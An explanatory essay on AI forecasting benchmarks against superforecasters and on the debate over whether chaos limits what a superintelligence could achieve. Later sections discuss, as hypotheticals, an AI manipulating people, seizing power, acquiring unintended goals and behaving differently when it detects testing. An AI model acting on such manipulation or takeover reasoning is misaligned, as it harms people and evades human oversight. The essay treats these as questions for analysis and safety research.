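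In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the gap had narrowed. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131 (lower is better). GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) put the gap at 0.017, about a year's progress at the recent rate, and projected that it would close that November.

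The gap between language models and superforecasters closed sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

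The human baseline in this comparison is weak. It comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered none of the same questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

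To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, ForecastBench uses the market as a common baseline and subtracts its Brier score from theirs. This method understates the skill of newer systems if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and overstates it if markets have become less accurate.

### Do the models beat the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives models in its main competition a recent market price, usually ten days old. Repeating that price is a good forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that it was just copying them.

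*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, calculates the score a forecaster would get by simply copying the price. On the benchmark's index, 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models' forecasts were therefore slightly less accurate than the price they were given. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price.

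Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, a harder test because that price was newer than the one the models were given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few entries will look good by luck.

The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, beating the market's Brier score by 0.017 and 0.022 respectively. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, and the uncertainty in each margin is several times the difference between the two margins. Cassi's lead on the index, 76.6 to 75.6 on 11 August 2026, is therefore no evidence that it forecasts better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the superforecasters led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. Their score later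 fell, although their forecasts had not changed, because harder questions entered the pool and lowered the index for the same performance.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, markets and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. When the event happens, a 92% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.006 and a certain forecast gets 0, so this one meeting shows very little.

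### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament of 173 bots and 297 questions, of which the Pros answered 99. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

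Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and does the same for the Pros. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 · ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they gave the true outcome 49% whenever the Pros gave it 60%.

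| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The newest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A score of −0.26 is equivalent to forecasting 59.8% when the Pros forecast 60%. The p-value of 0.935 implies an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, so either team could be somewhat better.

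For the first year, the bots did not narrow the gap with the Pros, although the models behind them were getting better. Almost the whole gap then disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. On the shared questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

AI has already won against a broader field. On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. But the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, so the matches against the Pros are a better test.

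### More thinking or more reading?

The improvement from GPT-4 to the systems of 2026 shows that money and computing have produced better forecasts, but it doesn't show how. Metaculus made one direct comparison by running 65 of its own bots with the same prompt and scoring them against each other. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 points when it reasoned for longer before answering and 6.5 when it didn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2. Longer reasoning probably helps a little, though the margins of error overlap in both cases. The older GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3.

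Adding bots to a team improves its score only up to a point. In the spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Much of the advantage seems to come from reading. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another, it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. In such cases, computation works as a kind of measurement, because it recovers public facts that would take a person too much work to find. It can't recover a decision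 that a president has kept secret or has not yet made.

Forecasting bots have not needed large budgets to win. The winner of the Metaculus Cup, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

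A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts this among the essay's predictions that events have falsified or soon will. Events have not falsified it so far, because it allows AI to catch up with human forecasters, and the best evidence shows that AI has done no more than that. The Pros' team score only combines separate forecasts, so the bots have not yet beaten the kind of team that Narayanan and Kapoor described, whose members can discuss a question and use software. The tournaments also mix geopolitics with business, sport and science, and a lead in forecasting car sales would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting wars.

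Still, the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in mid-2025, when the Pros were 20 points ahead. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. But the scores in the table are consistent both with bots approaching a ceiling just above human performance and with bots being about to go far beyond it.

### A ceiling or a temporary plateau

Level scores for a year or two won't by themselves prove that forecasters have reached the limit. The spring tournament had 99 questions and a margin of error of 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen tournaments of that size. At three tournaments a year, a small AI lead could go undetected for more than four years.

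Forecasters also can't tell from their own records that they have reached the limit. Suppose half of a set of events each have an 80% chance of happening and the other half a 20% chance. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart forecasts 50% every time. Half of the events happen, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. Someone who can tell the events apart scores 0.16 and is just as well calibrated.

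Past results give conflicting hints about how much forecasting can still improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that little predictable variation remains. The post replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly to keep results uncertain. Markets in the study improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points for sport, while Metaculus' Pros improve on it by 0.13 on their questions. The Pros' remaining Brier score is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of this is p(1 − p). The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

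Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence that forecasts can improve, because chance would produce errors in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of its examples, from summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. These misses are not independent, since one wrong assumption about the pace of progress could explain them all, but that would be model error, which a better forecaster could avoid.

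Researchers could look for a ceiling on forecast accuracy by varying one thing at a time on the same live questions. If longer reasoning and larger models stop helping but new data still does, the limit is measurement. If new data doesn't help either, and systems with quite different designs give nearly the same probabilities, a ceiling becomes more likely, though systems trained on the same texts may also make the same mistakes. Researchers could also compare forecasts over different time ranges. If AI matched people at three months but beat them at two years, that would show human forecasters had been well below the limit at the longer range. Metaculus Cup forecasts extend only four months ahead, and competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them over years.

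A government choosing what to do also needs forecasts of what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, repeatedly. They can also replay it unchanged and count how often each outcome occurs, which gives them the true p for every question and therefore the lowest possible Brier score.

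## Advanced AI: the dispute over whether intelligence has a ceiling

Forecasting tournaments have not yet shown whether AI will far surpass the best human forecasters or level off just above them. The same question arises for other intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and people who discuss it often assume it could do almost anything. Heninger and Johnson challenged that assumption in 2023. Their critics mostly accept that prediction has limits, but dispute how much those limits would hold back a very capable AI.

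### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence generously. It can have any amount of thinking power and memory, but it has to obey the laws of physics. Anything it cannot do is therefore also impossible for a less capable system. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some uncertainty about the present always remains.
2. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows until nobody can predict what will happen.
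3. Many tasks require someone to predict what would follow from each possible choice.
4. If those predictions are impossible, even unlimited intelligence cannot raise performance above a low ceiling.

The first two steps are well established. For example, the error in a measurement accurate to nine significant digits needs only about 30 doublings to become as large as the measured value. Whether the third step holds depends on the task.

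*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts, gives an extreme case. In a story that circulates among people who worry about AI, a system locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice. This starts a chain of events, too subtle for any human to follow, that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would at some point depend on the outcome of a chaotic process. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

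Heninger and Johnson also list three weaknesses in their general argument. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and a controller can sometimes choose which chaotic pattern a system follows. They conclude that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones. They also suggest that any intelligent planner has a reason to make the world less chaotic, because plans then work better. City planners already try to make traffic less chaotic. Changing a system can therefore raise the skill ceiling, even if nobody gets better at predicting the original system.

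### Chaos in the brain

The argument would matter most if it applied to people, because an AI that could predict exactly how someone would react could also manipulate them. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos*, the strongest evidence of chaos in the nervous system comes from single cells. A squid's giant nerve fibre rests at one extreme of the surrounding sodium concentration, fires regularly at the other, and fires in unpredictable bursts in between.

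AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence at larger scales. In one network of nerve cells from guinea pigs, small errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a measurement with nine significant digits would be useless within 0.3 seconds. In another experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retina. Below 9 flashes per second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeated only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic.

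The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up irregular activity from millions of cells at once, and researchers disagree about whether it is chaos or noise. During an epileptic seizure the activity is clearly chaotic, and errors double in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes from such figures that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, an AI could not test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and pick the one with the best effect. Heninger and Johnson also suggested that chaos might make human-level AI harder to build, because it makes brains harder to copy. That concern has become less important because developers have built very capable systems without copying a brain.

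A person's choices can be predictable even when their individual nerve cells are not. Suppose that someone orders tea or coffee depending on which drink most of 1,000 nerve cells signal, and that nobody can predict any single cell's signal. If each cell independently has a 55% chance of signaling tea, the person orders tea 99.9% of the time, but if the chance is 50.5%, this falls to about 61%. In this simple model, chaos matters mainly when the options are almost equal. Real nerve cells influence one another, so their errors cancel less reliably.

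AI Impacts similarly argues that if activity at some level of the brain, such as the firing of whole cells, is not chaotic, the random motion of molecules below that level averages out and never affects behaviour. Nobody has shown how often this happens. Heninger and Johnson also accept that much of what people do is predictable. They suspect that the best way to predict it is the ordinary one of imagining oneself in another person's position, and that a detailed simulation might do worse, as a detailed weather model does worse than long-run averages beyond its forecast horizon.

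Manipulation doesn't require predicting how each person will react. A fraudster who writes to 1,000 people, each with a 0.5% chance of falling for the trick, has a 99% chance of fooling at least one, without knowing in advance which. A manipulator in conversation can adjust each sentence to the person's last reaction. AI Impacts argues that complete control of a brain would require corrections more than once a second, some of them at microscopic points inside it. That is a good argument against the possibility of controlling someone's every thought, but a salesperson only has to get the customer to sign a contract.

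The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since even a clever adult struggles to talk a child into giving up a toy. But the adult often gets the toy by offering a different one. Heninger and Johnson suggested studying the most effective brainwashing people have managed, which would give a lower bound on what persuasion can achieve, but had not done so.

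### Working around the unpredictable

Critics object that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from achieving much, it should also have prevented people from travelling to the Moon and surviving in Antarctica. To defend a low general ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world.

Nobody has shown that human performance is close to a general ceiling, but Heninger and Johnson do not claim this, and they write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room above human performance. The objection therefore counts against a general ceiling but not against ceilings on particular tasks. Its supporters have not shown that a great deal of regularity remains to be found, and the amount seems to vary by field. Neural networks found enough in past weather records to make good forecasts, while thousands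 of models found almost nothing new in a large survey of children.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) gives a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level at least somewhat. Biological constraints, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy the brain consumes, limit human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if they had stopped its growth at exactly the point where more intelligence would no longer help.

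A planner can also avoid steps that depend on unpredictable events, or prepare for several outcomes. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If a single failure ruins the plan, it works 11% of the time. If the planner notices failures and can try each step up to three times, with the same chance each time, the plan works 92% of the time, even though the planner still cannot predict which attempts will fail.

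This works only when the planner can try again after failing. An AI that tried to seize power and failed would probably alert the people who could stop it. Some goals also depend on events that can't be predicted. A planner couldn't promise today that a hurricane will reach a particular city next September, however carefully it chose its steps, unless someone first learned to control hurricanes.

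People can deliberately make themselves unpredictable to an opponent. AI Impacts lists dice among the inventions that make use of chaos. Someone who rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors will, in the long run, win, lose and draw equally often against any opponent who cannot see or influence the die, however intelligent. The die therefore puts a ceiling on skill in this game, even when a child plays a superintelligence, though the superintelligence can respond by choosing a different contest.

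An AI could outdo people without reaching the limits of physics. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* compares an AI to an expert at a board game, who cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move but beats a novice by reacting better as the game develops. The paper cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. An AI with more working memory could track many more.

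Small advantages also add up. An AI with a 55% chance of winning each of a thousand separate contests would win the majority almost every time, but it would have a 45% chance of losing a single decisive contest at the same odds. Resources can outweigh skill. A chess program that beats every grandmaster from the usual starting position would lose if it started with only a king and a few pawns. Whether an AI could overpower people therefore depends on how well it can predict, what it controls, and how many chances it gets.

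### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence gives less of an advantage as plans reach further ahead. A sophisticated model can forecast next week's events much better than a simple rule, but over a long enough period neither does better than a rough guess. They therefore expect AI to be most useful for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software, and less useful for leading companies or countries.

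Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can justify each proposal by a result that people can measure, such as a larger market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that succeeds only after years and that nobody else can check, so the company would have to trust it. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage. For the same reason, they think that people with AI tools could hold their own against an AI pursuing long-term goals against human interests.

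Their evidence about people comes from Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

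Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. The table supports their claim only weakly, because chief executives of large firms score almost as high as lawyers and well above chief executives of small firms, who probably have to plan less far ahead. Differences among people also cannot show what an intelligence far outside the human range could achieve.

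AI Impacts offers another explanation, which is that if a chief executive also needs charisma, companies will accept somewhat less intelligence to get it, because few people have exceptional amounts of both. Heninger and Johnson agree with Barak and Edelman that extra intelligence brings smaller gains when a system is hard to predict, but they point out that finding the best rules of thumb for such a system can be very difficult. They also think the length of a plan is a poor measure unless it accounts for how chaotic the system is, since an eclipse a century away is easier to predict than a pinball a few seconds from now. They think people with limited AI tools are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

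Feedback can also make up for poor long-range predictions in running a company. An AI that makes slightly better decisions each month can build a growing advantage over ten years, even if it cannot predict what will happen in the tenth. The division between long-term and short-term work is less clear than Barak and Edelman suggest. A reader of their essay pointed out that scientists also follow long-term research programmes, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman completed.

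Barak and Edelman gave a separate reason why long-range planning might be hard for AI to learn. If a program is rewarded only for completing a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts at a 100-step task earn the reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task do. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible when running a company. Trainers can reduce this difficulty by rewarding progress along the way, if they can recognise it.

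### Learning from little data

People who disagree about the ceiling also disagree about how much an intelligence could learn from the data it already has. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. Stars begin to flicker, and over about six weeks they transmit a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Scientists study it for ten years before the next grid arrives. They infer the physics of the senders' universe from a series of such grids. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans eventually outwit them.

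Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would already be considering Einstein's.

In theory, one bit of data can on average at best halve the number of equally likely hypotheses, so 20 bits can pick out one hypothesis in about a million. A single video frame contains millions of bits. But a bit helps only if it would probably have been different under a different hypothesis, and most bits in a video are redundant or have nothing to do with gravity.

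The physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), makes this objection with a calculation. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, so two falling apples should drift together. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = G · m² / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) · 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing this force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In 10 seconds, each apple moves about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres towards the other. titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because titotal didn't divide by the mass, but the conclusion is the same. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, each apple moves about a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes on the apples several billion times harder than their gravity does.

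More videos would not necessarily help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, which might draw them together. Averaging cannot remove a systematic error like that. Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between masses in the laboratory. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. One of the main early tests was the orbit of Mercury, which turns by about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

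titotal's essay began with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so no viewer could have deduced either one from what produced the pictures.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky is writing about thinking of a theory, which requires imagination and mathematics, while titotal is writing about having grounds to believe it. In the online discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, one participant suggested that quantum theory almost forces weak gravity to behave as Einstein described, which might lead a reasoner to think of general relativity early. titotal replied that Newton's law is much shorter to write down and easier to compute. Without a measurement for which the two theories give different predictions, a careful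 reasoner would have no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

A real AI would also have far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. It could read the results of centuries of experiments, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that recorded material could teach it much about software, mathematics and even social behaviour without new interaction. The paper predicts that physics would still require new experiments.

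Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to find the correct explanation. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely, and each experiment takes a month and has two possible results. If every experiment eliminates half of the remaining explanations, 20 experiments are enough. If each one eliminates only a tenth, it takes about 131. A scientist who designs better experiments would finish in under two years instead of eleven, but no amount of thought could reliably reduce the number below 20. Several laboratories working at once could save more time.

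The mathematical results of 2026, such as OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming, came in a field where this limit does not apply. A proof follows from its assumptions, so a mathematician needs no measurements, and a computer can check the result. Theoretical physics has a similar advantage when the work is calculation. The physics blog 4gravitons describes how an AI program, Claude Science, took a significant next step in an existing research programme for about $1,000 by following a difficult but known method.

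AI has advanced less evenly in experimental science. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, explains that machine learning has spread unevenly across physics because its branches differ in scale, equipment and standards of evidence. Many current applications speed up work that physicists already do. In chemistry, researchers need better measurements to find out how much solubility models could still improve. These examples suggest that AI's progress in experimental science will depend more on how quickly people and robots can run experiments, not that AI is weak at such work.

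### Predicting the AI itself

The same limits on prediction also apply to people who want to use advanced AI safely, because they need to predict what it will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem in an essay for a competition on the risks of AI. They consider it more basic than giving an AI the right goals, since nobody can know that its goals are right without some way of predicting how it will behave.

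An observer can predict that an AI will succeed without predicting each of its actions. A spectator cannot foresee the next move of the Go program AlphaGo but can be confident that it will help the program win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this confidence depends on knowing the program's goal. A modern AI acquires its goals in training, and they may differ from the ones its developers intended. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze might instead acquire a preference for red floors and start painting floors red.

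In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program is safe. An AI could be designed to run any given program and harm people if, and only if, that program stops, so a perfect safety test would also solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. But as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the same reasoning shows that no procedure can recognise every program that works as a calculator. Engineers still make reliable calculators because they need to understand only the programs they build.

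Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore offer a different argument, which assumes that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an AI's decisions would be safe, the AI could run it on itself and know the answer in advance. That would contradict the assumption, so no such procedure can exist.

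The assumption is the weak point, because it rests only on intuition. If a chess program can output only legal moves, we know before it starts calculating that its next move will be legal, although we don't know which move it will be. A guarantee of safety would be a similarly broad limit on a program's output. It is difficult to provide in practice because programmers can define a legal move exactly, but nobody can yet define a harmless action as precisely.

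Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the argument also leaves open the possibility of showing that an AI is probably safe, since people often predict their own decisions with fair confidence. They object that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the margin of error. Repeated tests can provide that margin under favourable conditions. If an AI completes 3,000 independent test runs without causing harm, its developers can be 95% confident that it causes harm in fewer than one run in 1,000. At a million runs a day, that would still allow almost 1,000 harmful ones a day. The figure holds only if the AI is used in the same way as in the tests and behaves the same when it recognises that it is being tested.

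Some writers on AI safety argue that even an AI with good intentions could not control its own side effects. It would have to detect its effects on the world, predict where they lead, compare the outcome with its aims and correct any harm. It would miss something at each stage, and small errors could grow. The same is true of every factory and government. To show that advanced AI can never be safe, these writers would have to show that safety requires more control than the AI can have.
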